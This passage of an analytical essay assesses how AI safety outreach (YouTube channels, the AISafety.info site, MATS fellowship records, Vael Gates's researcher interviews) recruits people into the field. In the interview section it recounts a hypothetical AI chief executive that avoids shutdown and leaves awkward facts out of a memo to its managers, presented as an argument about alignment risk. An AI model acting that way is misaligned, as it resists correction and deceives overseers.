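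80,000 Hours dropped most of its YouTube sponsorships after checking whether the people they brought in were promising. It has published no comparable check on its own channel, though it may have run one privately. Mid-2026 would also have been too early for a proper test. Earlier users took about two years to go from first contact to a career change. If viewers take as long, career changes among people who discovered the charity through the first video, in July 2025, will come on average in the summer of 2027. The charity could prepare by recording now which newcomers found it through the channel, so that it can later ask them the same questions about jobs and counterfactuals that it asked its users in 2022.

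## The 2025 ranking of AI safety video makers by cost per minute watched

80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. Three months earlier, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) had also found viewing time hard to value when they tried to compare about ten channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, so they scored the quality of each channel's audience. Rob Miles's audience scored very high, partly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched or liked, and Miles's name came up first every time.

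Chen and Abramovitch both help to fund videos of this kind. Chen works for Manifund, a site where donors back projects, and Abramovitch gives out some of its money. In the newsletter version of their post, Chen says that videos had been among the site's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieved.

### How the score works

The score is the number of "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" a channel produces per dollar. A viewer minute is one person watching for one minute, and the adjustment consists of three weights:

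(views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message) ÷ cost

Abramovitch collected views and video lengths from YouTube with a short program. He assumed that people watched 33% of each video, unless a channel sent its own figures. Such guesses can be quite inaccurate. For example, he first assumed that people watched about half of each video by Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species (listed as AI Species in the ranking). Spartz told him that 30–35% was more realistic, then sent the real data.

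Cost includes the market value of unpaid work, so a channel doesn't look cheaper because its owner is living on savings. Abramovitch subtracts any revenue from the cost, which inflates the scores of channels that earn a lot. He put the cost of *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000. The net cost is therefore $250,000, which triples the podcast's score. If it broke even, its score would be infinite. Abramovitch acknowledges that this "somewhat breaks" the formula.

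The three weights are matters of judgement. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and higher for people who have more influence or money, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2, since anyone who watches YouTube has internet access and some free time. Fidelity of message measures how well a minute of video gets its point across compared with a minute of an average Miles video, which counts as 1. A channel gets 0.5 if two minutes of its videos are worth one minute of Miles. No channel except Miles's scored above 0.5. One reader of the newsletter would have preferred Anthropic's videos as the reference, because Miles is near the top of the range.

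Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. An evaluator who most wants viewers to move into AI safety might give a careers video 1 and a video calling for a pause in AI development 0.5. A campaigner might reverse those scores, so rankings for recruitment and public awareness could be quite different.

### The results

According to Abramovitch and Chen, good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The best performers were channels that earn money, such as AI Species and *The Cognitive Revolution*, and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. A donor could get about 10 minutes per dollar by paying people the world's average income to watch videos, or about 8 by buying ads on YouTube or during the Super Bowl. These last two figures are unadjusted, so they should be compared with the channels' unadjusted minutes.

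Michael Dickens, a reader, re-ranked the channels by views per dollar and then by combinations of views and minutes. The last column below is approximate because it is derived from Dickens's results and the 31.6 minutes per dollar that Abramovitch's data imply for Miles.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes watched per dollar, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 20 |
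| AI in Context | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 160 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 230 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 130 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 30 |
| *The Inside View* (Trazzi's podcast) | 7 | 60 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |

Rational Animations had the most views of any channel but ranked eighth, with or without the quality weights, because it had spent about $4.4 million. Abramovitch says this was more than all the other channels combined. AI in Context did well because of one hit video.

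Some of the inputs were badly wrong. Trazzi, who posts short clips from AI interviews on TikTok, reported that people had watched 4.15 million minutes of them. Even with Abramovitch's higher cost estimate, this gives 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality weight of 0.1, while Trazzi eventually settled on 1.0, so the adjusted score is either 16 or 160.

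### Working out Miles's score

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's channel at a cost of $1 million, or about $100,000 a year for ten years. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience had a quality weight of 12, and his fidelity weight is 1 by definition. His alignment weight must also have been 1, since Trazzi's comparison of the overall weights implies that his overall weight was 12. The score is therefore 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

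Miles replied that the estimate was far too low. His channel's real total was 46.4 million minutes, and his appearances on Computerphile, which the estimate seemed to leave out, had added another 97 million or so. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in funding. Each of these changes moves the score a great deal, as does giving his audience the weight of 4 that Rational Animations got:

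| Assumptions | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Abramovitch's original figures | 379 |
| The same, with an audience weight of 4 | 126 |
| Actual minutes on Miles's own channel, $1 million | 557 |
| Computerphile included, $1 million | 1,724 |
| Computerphile included, $300,000 | 5,747 |

The last row is too generous, because Computerphile has its own production costs and Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up by making videos. Another reader pointed out that some of Miles's grants had paid for other projects, which would lower the cost of his videos. Still, reasonable people could choose assumptions that differ by a factor of ten or more, and cost per minute watched doesn't measure whether the videos changed anyone's career.

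### The informal poll of about 50 people

The poll grew out of a disagreement over whether the ranking should include the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews prominent people in AI and other fields. Chen wanted to include it, but Abramovitch thought few of its episodes were about AI safety. So Abramovitch asked people questions such as "who is your favourite AI safety creator" and which AI safety YouTubers they watched or used to watch. Patel's name didn't come up, and Miles was the clear winner.

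Abramovitch says this led him to create the audience-quality weight and to rate Miles's audience much higher than the others. Miles ranks about seventh of ten on unadjusted minutes per dollar. His audience weight of 12 puts him above the range for good channels, while the weight given to Rational Animations would put him below it.

Abramovitch later described, as well as he could remember, who the 50 were. Over three days he asked anyone who seemed friendly enough at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday, which gave him about 46 people. He messaged the other four, who were acquaintances in AI safety. He had not been looking for people in the field, and there is no record of how many of the 46 worked in it, though he accepted that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety.

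The answers show that Miles is famous in this group. As Trazzi pointed out, they are much weaker evidence about his audience, because promising people could all watch Miles and still be a small share of his viewers. If everyone working in AI safety in 2025 had subscribed to his channel, they would have made up less than 1% of its subscribers. Abramovitch had a better argument for the high weight, which was that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile and are young people who enjoy technical problems. That argument doesn't depend on the poll, and it seems plausible.

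People's favourite channel may also differ from the one that brought them into the field. AI in Context was among the next most popular answers, with people often just saying "Aric", after its presenter. The channel had released its first full video only about two months earlier, so hardly any of them could have entered the field because of it. People in AI safety evidently watch videos about their own subject, and a channel can become well known among them very quickly. Miles also had an advantage with any question about "AI safety YouTubers" because, as Trazzi noted, Miles was the earliest, was almost the only one for years, and shows his face in his videos.

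According to the original post, a few people volunteered that they "have careers in AI safety, at least partially due to his videos". Three days later, in a reply to Trazzi, Abramovitch put the number at three and said they worked in AI safety because of the videos, without the "partially". Three out of 50 is 6%, and even if the 50 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The share among people who work in AI safety could be higher, since some of the 50 presumably did not. Abramovitch also hadn't asked how anyone got into the field, so others may have entered it because of the videos and not mentioned it.

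### Is Miles a common entry point?

Spartz made a much stronger claim in the discussion below the post. He argued that long videos influence people more than short ones, and offered as evidence that "a large chunk" of the people in AI safety name Miles as their entry point. He gave no survey, count or example. Spartz makes long videos himself and may well have heard this story many times, but video makers probably hear such stories more often than other people do. Trazzi has likewise met "quite a few people" from AI safety organisations and training programmes who said they had discovered the subject through *The Inside View*.

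In an advertisement for a video-making fellowship, Mox claims more modestly that Miles "has inspired dozens of career changes", but doesn't give a source for the figure either. Three dozen people would be about 3% of the field in 2025, which is easy to believe and which few of the surveys would have detected. A "large chunk" suggests more like a fifth, or 220 people. The existing surveys can't rule that out, because none with published results included a question to people in AI safety about where they first heard of the field. The estimate that half of AI Safety Support's respondents came from Miles's audience doesn't support the claim either, because it is about how people found the survey.

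### Minutes watched or actions taken

Several readers objected to counting minutes. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the second adds up to more minutes. Dickens thought the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. If so, the formula favours long videos, and the finding that short clips are poor value results from measuring in minutes.

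Abramovitch replied that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly. He asked readers whether they had ever acted on a video of a minute or less, and said people often seem to need one to three years of contact with EA material before they change careers. His point is fair for careers, since a single short clip is unlikely to be enough. But the total minutes are the same whether one person watches for ten hours or 600 people watch for one minute each, and the ranking didn't use YouTube's estimates of how many different people watch a channel.

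Abramovitch also said he ultimately wanted to buy things like engagement, career changes, protests and letters to the government. Trazzi (2025) argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that if those are the goals, minutes are the wrong proxy, and the ranking should start with a channel it had left out. That channel, Siliconversations, released a video in May 2025 urging viewers to email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood from people at both organisations, produced far fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, that is less than 0.15 per 100 views.

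Trazzi attributed this to the entire Siliconversations video being about sending an email. He proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by successful actions per view, keeping the existing quality weights and adding new ones for originality and for filling a gap. Views then cancel out, so 80,000 views at 2.5% count as 2,000 emails. This measures something that people did, but sending an email in 17 seconds is a much smaller step than starting a career. Trazzi acknowledged that the formula might miss long-term effects, since some videos are only the first step in a change that takes years. He suggested treating introductory clips and technical explainers as separate stages in a process that ends with people working in the field, and comparing videos within each stage.

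Another of his suggestions would be more useful for studying careers. Miles had recently made a video giving AI safety career advice, which linked to 80,000 Hours' advising service. 80,000 Hours could check whether applications rose after the video came out, and whether any of those applicants later found jobs.

One reader, Lucia, wanted the ranking to cover the whole chain from money and time to a finished video, then views, shares and comments, then changes in what viewers know and do, and finally lower risk from AI. The score covers the early links and relies on guesses for part of the rest. Another reader, lilly, compared a viewer minute to a charity's mosquito net, whose value depends on how many malaria cases it prevents. Researchers have measured that link for nets in trials, but there is no similar evidence linking videos to careers.

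According to Martin Percy, who makes interactive training films, YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or behaved differently afterwards. He thought the post's title would have been more accurate if it had referred to cost per view. The figures that platforms do provide cover only the early steps. One of Trazzi's TikTok clips had 1.4 million views, about 217,000 people watched it to the end, and 11,000 followed the account. Following an account shows some interest, but nobody knows what those 11,000 people did next.

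Some of this can be measured in other ways. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works with newspapers and magazines, said it had surveyed people before and after they saw its material, and that on average 22% had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI threatens human existence. A student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test the ranking's quality weights against real viewers. The student planned to show videos to eight groups of ten people, measure how much they understood and whether they wanted to learn more, and have three trained raters score about 50 videos. Such a study could replace some of Abramovitch's guesses about fidelity. It would provide little evidence about audience quality, since every viewer would be someone willing to attend a screening in Berkeley.

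### Paid collaborations with established creators

The ranking covers channels that the AI safety community runs or funds. Campaigners have increasingly paid popular creators to cover AI safety instead. Besides the collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 content projects through a programme it started in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

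Part of this growth reflects a change in advertising generally. Sponsors paid for 54% more YouTube videos in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025). Total views of sponsored videos rose by only 28%, so the average sponsored video got fewer views.

ControlAI doesn't publish what it pays. Spartz estimated that a sponsor would pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views, or 14 to 33 views per dollar. That is slightly worse than AI in Context and better than Miles or Rational Animations. But the sponsor may get only a short mention, and the viewers came for something else.

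These sponsors mostly want public awareness and political pressure, and a general audience helps with both. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. The creators don't have to be convinced of existential risk either. Green said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

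The other political side appears to use the same method. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The number of people that campaign brought into AI research would be a poor measure of its success, and ControlAI's results are also a poor test of whether explainer videos recruit people.

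Some of the new money goes to recruiting people who make videos. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including one who had previously made videos about romance novels, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. Mox advertised 20 places on a three-month programme and justified the cost by citing a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar.

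## Visitor records of AISafety.info and applicant records of training programmes

Someone who becomes interested in AI risk through a video may then look up their objections on a website and, a few years later, apply for a research fellowship. The people who run the website can count visitors but lose track of them when they leave. The fellowship's staff know who applied and who got in, but may not know where applicants first heard of AI risk. Rob Miles is connected to both kinds of organisation, since he founded the question-and-answer site AISafety.info and the fellowship MATS has advertised on his channel.

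### How AISafety.info works

Volunteers built the site in their spare time and did much of the work on Miles's Discord chat server. They call both the project and its chatbot Stampy. Some people thought the name wouldn't seem serious enough, so the team also made a more sober version of the site, according to *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*.

AISafety.info covers a narrow subject, which its page *What is this site about?* defines as human extinction caused by future AI systems that can outsmart people and act in ways nobody intended. The site's writers try to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree, and they don't campaign for particular policies.

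A guide to a writing weekend in June 2023 explains how AISafety.info produces an answer. A writer picks a question from a list or proposes a new one, then drafts a few paragraphs in a shared document, with links to further reading. Other people comment on the draft, and a reviewer normally checks it before publication. Writers could use a language model for the first draft if they said so and took responsibility for its mistakes.

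AISafety.info has also paid people to write. Its *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months to summarise ideas from across the field. After two rounds of the fellowship, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, which invited readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum to try the site in 2023.

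Visitors start with a few example questions, and opening one brings up others related to it. They can also search, request an answer that doesn't exist yet, or use the chatbot. If a human-written answer fits the question, the chatbot gives it. Otherwise it searches a chosen set of AI safety articles, passes the relevant extracts to a language model, and shows the model's summary with links to the sources. The chatbot sometimes makes things up, as AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns.

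The site suits people who have just watched a video and have questions. The team planned a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel and wanted one link to work for sceptics, curious readers and people hoping to do research. But one person who read the introduction as a complete beginner would have got stuck on the first sentence, which calls AI systems "increasingly capable" without saying of what. The site may therefore work better as a second step than as a first exposure to AI safety.

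### Visitors and what they did

The team gave two visitor figures in 2023, both from before the soft launch. Steven Kaas, who led the writers, reported 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days in a comment on AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, a funding application on Manifund. The other was about 20,000 a month across all the project's web addresses. Kaas thought the first figure was a poor guide to the longer term because the team had made almost no effort to attract visitors.

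On one occasion, someone asked what types of users the site attracted and how it helped them. On the other, someone asked how many visitors ended up wanting to get involved. The replies covered traffic and plans for promotion, but not what visitors did afterwards.

A site with 15,000 visitors a month could have a large effect on the field or almost none. That traffic amounts to 180,000 people a year if nobody returns in a later month. If one in 10,000 of them took a job in AI safety because of the site, that would add 18 people a year, which is a lot for a field of about 1,100. If one in a million did, it would add one person every five or six years.

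AISafety.info's *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* contains one person's notes on screen recordings from June to early August 2024. The reviewer watched every recording they could find of somebody using the chatbot. Most of the early ones were tests by developers. Many visitors scrolled briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to a second question. The reviewer concluded that most visitors were only casually interested.

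Only a few outsiders typed sincere questions of their own. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't simply change its own objective. A game programmer in Cape Town was "considering jumping ship to work on AI safety" and wanted advice. The reviewer thought the chatbot answered both well. We don't know whether the programmer changed jobs, because the recordings end when the visitor leaves. The programmer was also already considering the move before typing the question, so the chatbot could at most have helped with a later step.

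Other visitors got no answer. One asked whether AI would kill everyone and got an error message, and another was still waiting after a few minutes. The notes don't give the number of recordings, so they can't show how common any of this was. They also cover only chatbot users, who may be quite different from people who read the written answers.

The chatbot has since improved a lot, according to a member of the AISafety.info team who commented on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*. That post introduces a rival chatbot, whose makers collect each user's age and profession to learn which arguments work for whom. The commenter disliked having to give these details before getting a reply. Asking visitors for personal details may therefore drive some of them away.

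Another commenter suggested a before-and-after test with about 300 people. Each person would list the three events most likely to cause human extinction, use the chatbot, and then make the list again. The commenter's group had tried this with newspaper articles and videos, and recalled that typically between 30% and 65% of people added AI to their list or moved it up. Such a test could show whether the site changes people's minds, but it would not measure its effect on careers. People also often give the answer they think a researcher wants when they have just read the researcher's material.

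### What funders and donors say about the site

By the time of its Manifund application, the project had received about $100,000 for paid writing, including $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund later made two grants that partly supported the site: $121,575 to Miles for a year of videos and other outreach, and $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that looks after about 15 projects.

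*Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, explains both decisions. Zhang thought that Miles's other projects were probably less valuable than his videos, but that this was hard to assess because much of the evidence was private. Those projects include advising researchers on how to communicate their work, so Zhang was not assessing the site alone. The fund manager who investigated the grant still considered the other projects well worth funding.

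The fund managers disagreed about the second grant. Oliver Habryka had heard of many people who had benefited from the nonprofit's help, but others worried that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through its projects might be unimpressed with the whole field. Surveys of people in the field would miss any newcomers who were put off. The report has no visitor numbers for the site and no example of a career the site changed.

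The project later ran short of money. AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, says that the project had halved its spending to $6,000 a month and had received $395 of the $40,000 it was trying to raise. Three donors left comments on the fundraising page, AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, but none mentions anybody who entered the field because of the site. One calls the project important infrastructure, one says that outreach is underfunded, and the third mostly praises Miles's videos.

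None of these records links a visitor to a later course or job. The writers would be much easier to follow, since the team knows their names and there were only five to ten of them at a time. The organisers hoped that writing answers would help aspiring researchers get started. The site may well have done more for the careers of a few writers than for those of its thousands of readers, and visitor numbers would not show this.

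Surveys of the field would probably miss AISafety.info's influence too. Most of the influences reported in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey dated from before the site's soft launch. A survey with an option for question-and-answer sites would have to name AISafety.info, because people who tick "website" could equally mean 80,000 Hours or LessWrong.

### How selective fellowships have become

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort and has unusually detailed records of who applies. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts, including the one that started in summer 2026, to improve the programme's selection process.

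For that cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* A language model first screened out the 10% who clearly fell short. MATS then made the biggest cut, scoring the remaining applicants on their research, technical and other skills and advancing 804. Those 804 applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. The 63 ranked applicants who didn't get an offer went on a waiting list.

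Competition for places has increased greatly since 2022. The figures for summer 2024 to winter 2025–26 come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Applicants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 4.3% or about 7% |
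| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% |

MATS calculated the summer 2025 rate in two ways, once for everyone who began an application and once for those who completed every stage. The apparent rise from 4.3% to 5.7% may therefore be due to a difference in counting.

Many other fellowships are even more selective. Two MATS cohorts make up about a tenth of the people who are expected to complete a fellowship in 2026. Between 15 and 20 programmes prepare people for policy and governance work, and probably a few hundred people finish one each year.

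By the programme's own count, about 80% of the people who took part in MATS before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Getting into MATS is therefore a fairly good sign that someone will enter the field. Rejection is a much weaker sign that they won't, because people can apply again or get in some other way. In 2026, 569 applicants (about 26%) had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

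### How applicants found the programme

In 2023, MATS advertised its summer programme with a Twitter post and a shout-out on Miles's explainer channels on YouTube and TikTok. It expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat. While applications were still open, it reported that it had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants from these sources".

More may have come later, since people often apply just before a deadline. But only 461 people applied for the summer in total, not many more than the 429 who applied for the following winter. If many of Miles's viewers had applied, the gap should have been larger, unless fewer people came from other sources. MATS was also advertising to AI safety student groups, and some students probably saw both the group's message and the shout-out.

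The small response doesn't show that Miles's videos have little influence on careers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes the ideal applicant as having experience of postgraduate-level technical research and knowing as much about AI safety as someone who had completed an introductory course. Most viewers of a YouTube video would need years to reach that level. Those who were ready to apply had often been interested in AI safety for some time, and the shout-out may only have told them about the deadline.

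"How did you hear of this programme?" is therefore a different question from "How did you first hear of AI risk?" Ines, the invented researcher who watched Computerphile at 16, might answer "my university group" to the first question and "a Computerphile video" to the second. Someone else might have heard of AI risk from a friend and of the fellowship from Miles. A programme that recorded only how people heard of it would count Miles's influence on the second person but not on Ines.

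Rocket and colleagues report the answers to a third kind of question, in which fellows completed the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" Of those who took part that winter, 24% said they would most likely be doing AI safety research on their own without a mentor, 13% doing it with a mentor, and 21% working at a technology company on something else. At most 37% therefore expected to be doing AI safety research without MATS. These answers are still guesses, but fellows gave them at the start of the programme, about the next few months.

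MATS's 2026 application form came closer to recording people's history. Applicants ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as a course or a research programme, and wrote how long they had been involved. An answer of "three years" gives a rough starting date but doesn't show what happened at that point. Because of an error in the form, people who ticked "research program" got the follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa, so the answers about which courses and programmes people had taken are reliable only for those who ticked both.

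MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether this history helped applicants. It compared randomly chosen applicants whom a mentor had ranked with randomly chosen applicants whom no mentor had ranked. The ranked applicant had the higher number of activities 52.5% of the time and the longer involvement 59.7% of the time, though only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer about length of involvement. A measure with no predictive value would score 50%. Someone who has just discovered AI safety is therefore at only a modest disadvantage, at least among people who feel ready to apply.

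Applicants also had to put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how well their order matched its own. Of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, 15.1% were ranked by mentors, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Watching good videos or reading AISafety.info might improve someone's score, but so might a course or a year on LessWrong. Much of the difference arose before mentors saw any applications, because applicants with low scores were less likely to reach that stage.

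Connections to people in the field also seem to help. A reference from an AI safety organisation was more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. Someone who has learned only from videos is unlikely to have one. But people with these references have often done relevant work already, so the reference itself may not be why they were selected.

### Applicants and entrants

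A source can supply many applicants but few fellows. In an invented example, 300 applicants first heard of AI risk from a video and nine got offers, while 150 first heard of it at a university group and 30 got offers. Video accounts for twice as many applicants as the groups but less than a third as many offers. Comparisons also need to account for which track people applied to. In 2026, MATS made offers to 6.4% of those who chose its empirical research track and 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, although many people chose more than one track.

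None of the main findings or recommendations in MATS's 2026 overview is about how applicants discovered the programme or the field. Adding a question to the application form about how people first heard of AI risk would take little effort. With more than 2,000 applicants, MATS could estimate quite precisely what share of them first heard of it from a video, but the share among people with offers would be much less certain. If six of the 126 people with offers had first heard of AI risk from a video, that would be 4.8%, but the true long-run share could be from about 2% to 10%. MATS would need several cohorts to narrow this down.

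MATS's records also can't replace those of programmes that people join at other stages. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches engineering skills for AI safety research, and AI Safety Camp and SPAR offer part-time research projects. Introductory courses are better than fellowships for asking people how they first encountered AI safety, because the students have had less time to forget, although many will never work in the field.

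Even a complete record of what led fellows to MATS wouldn't show how many extra people a video had brought into the field. MATS has a limited number of places, mainly because mentors have limited time. If a viewer of Miles's videos takes the last place, somebody on the waiting list misses out. The field gains the difference between what the two people would contribute, which may be small, unless the one who misses out finds another way in.

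Extra applicants matter more where places would otherwise stay empty. In summer 2023, one MATS mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met their standards, and several fellowships have recently accepted fewer people than they had room for. A video that led one suitable person to apply to such a programme could add someone to the field, while hundreds of unsuitable applicants would mostly create more work for staff.

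## Studies that gave AI researchers safety material and measured the response

MATS and Coefficient Giving collected their data from people who had already taken steps towards AI safety. A few researchers have instead presented arguments about AI risk to people outside the field and recorded what they thought afterwards. Their results include people who were unmoved by the arguments, so they largely avoid selecting on the outcome. However, the longest follow-up was about six months later, which is too soon to see most career changes.

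### An hour of conversation

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who tries to interest AI researchers in safety, interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 at random from researchers with papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked at universities, and PhD students were the largest group. While 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. For many of them, the interview was probably the first time anyone had explained the problem at length.

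Gates asked when, if ever, AI might be able to do every current human job, then used an imaginary AI chief executive to present two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. For example, the AI chief executive might leave awkward facts out of a one-page memo that its human managers had to approve.

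For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid. Common objections were that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, that they would catch faults in testing, and that people would supervise the systems.

Thirteen researchers were potentially interested in working on alignment, and three already worked on it. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates tended not to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, and recorded answers from only 55 people. The 13 are therefore better compared with all 97 researchers (13%) than with the 55 who answered (24%).

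In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that many interviewees took the question to be whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their current research. If so, recruiting them would have required more than persuading them that the risk is real. A computer vision researcher, for example, would also have needed an alignment problem in vision, which a video for the general public can't easily offer.

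### The follow-up after five to six months

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, asking for permission to share their transcripts and for answers to two yes-or-no questions. The other 11 had already given permission, and 82 of the 86 (95%) replied.

Forty-two people (51%) answered yes to "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and 12 (15%) answered yes to "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?"

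The 51% of respondents who reported a "lasting effect" didn't say which belief had changed, by how much, or in which direction, so the figure is not the share of researchers whom Gates persuaded. A researcher who left the interview more convinced that the worry was silly could also have answered yes. Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). Those 21 sceptics may have been persuaded later, or they may just have found the conversation interesting.

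None of the 12 people who took new actions had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had said they would not work on it, and the other five had no recorded answer. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and none had done anything new. This could be chance, because if each of the 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of them acted. Still, the result is a reason not to count people who express interest as recruits.

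"New actions" might include reading a paper, adding a paragraph on risks to a grant application, or starting a research project. The published answers don't show that any of the 12 moved into AI safety.

The study also had no comparison group, so people had to judge whether the interview or something else had changed their views. Some may have credited the interview out of politeness to an interviewer they had enjoyed talking to. Those who agreed to be interviewed were probably also more open to the subject than those who didn't.

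An interview is also a much stronger treatment than a video. Gates could find out what each person doubted and respond to it, and had their attention for most of an hour, whereas the average view of AI in Context's first video lasted about nine minutes. If an hour of personal conversation led 15% of researchers to do anything new at work, a video would presumably lead fewer to. Gates evidently thought the conversations were worth continuing, and later founded Arkose. According to Gates's comments under the name VG, Arkose offers individual calls to professors, PhD students and industry researchers interested in technical AI safety.

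### Which introductions researchers liked

Gates next worked with Collin Burns on a pilot study of introductory material. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, describe how about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and a third conference, ICLR, rated eight essays and recorded talks. They gave each item a score from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three scores gave this order:

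| Rank | Material | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | Blog posts |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Talk, first 48 minutes |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Essay |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Essay |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Essay |
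| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | Talk |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Essay |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Talk, first 37 minutes |

Second and third place were close, as were fourth and fifth. Participants preferred technical material written for, and usually by, machine-learning researchers. In their comments, several criticised philosophical or speculative arguments and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more empirical evidence.

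The list included no popular explainer video. The talks ranked second, sixth and last, so researchers didn't seem to object to the recorded format. But some may have read the transcripts instead of watching, an option the authors explained in replies to the EA Forum version of the post. The same people went through all eight items in a set order, so their reaction to one could have affected how they rated the next.

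Gates paid the participants after they finished. They knew who was running the survey and could probably guess that Gates supported AI safety work. This may have biased them towards Gates's own talk, although Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticise it.

A more serious objection, raised in the comments on the LessWrong version, was that the ratings measure whether people liked and agreed with a piece, so an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's posts come close to this, since they are mainly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow, with little about catastrophe. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field of research. Another replied that a gentle introduction might leave people more receptive to stronger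 arguments a year later. Gates agreed that the question mattered and said there was no data on it.

The study is still useful for interpreting surveys of insiders. Gates and Burns report that pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular in the EA community, yet these took the bottom three places in the study. A field-builder who chose materials by polling colleagues might therefore pick the wrong ones for AI researchers. Insiders could also overrate or underrate videos for this audience.

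### Small shifts after a short reading

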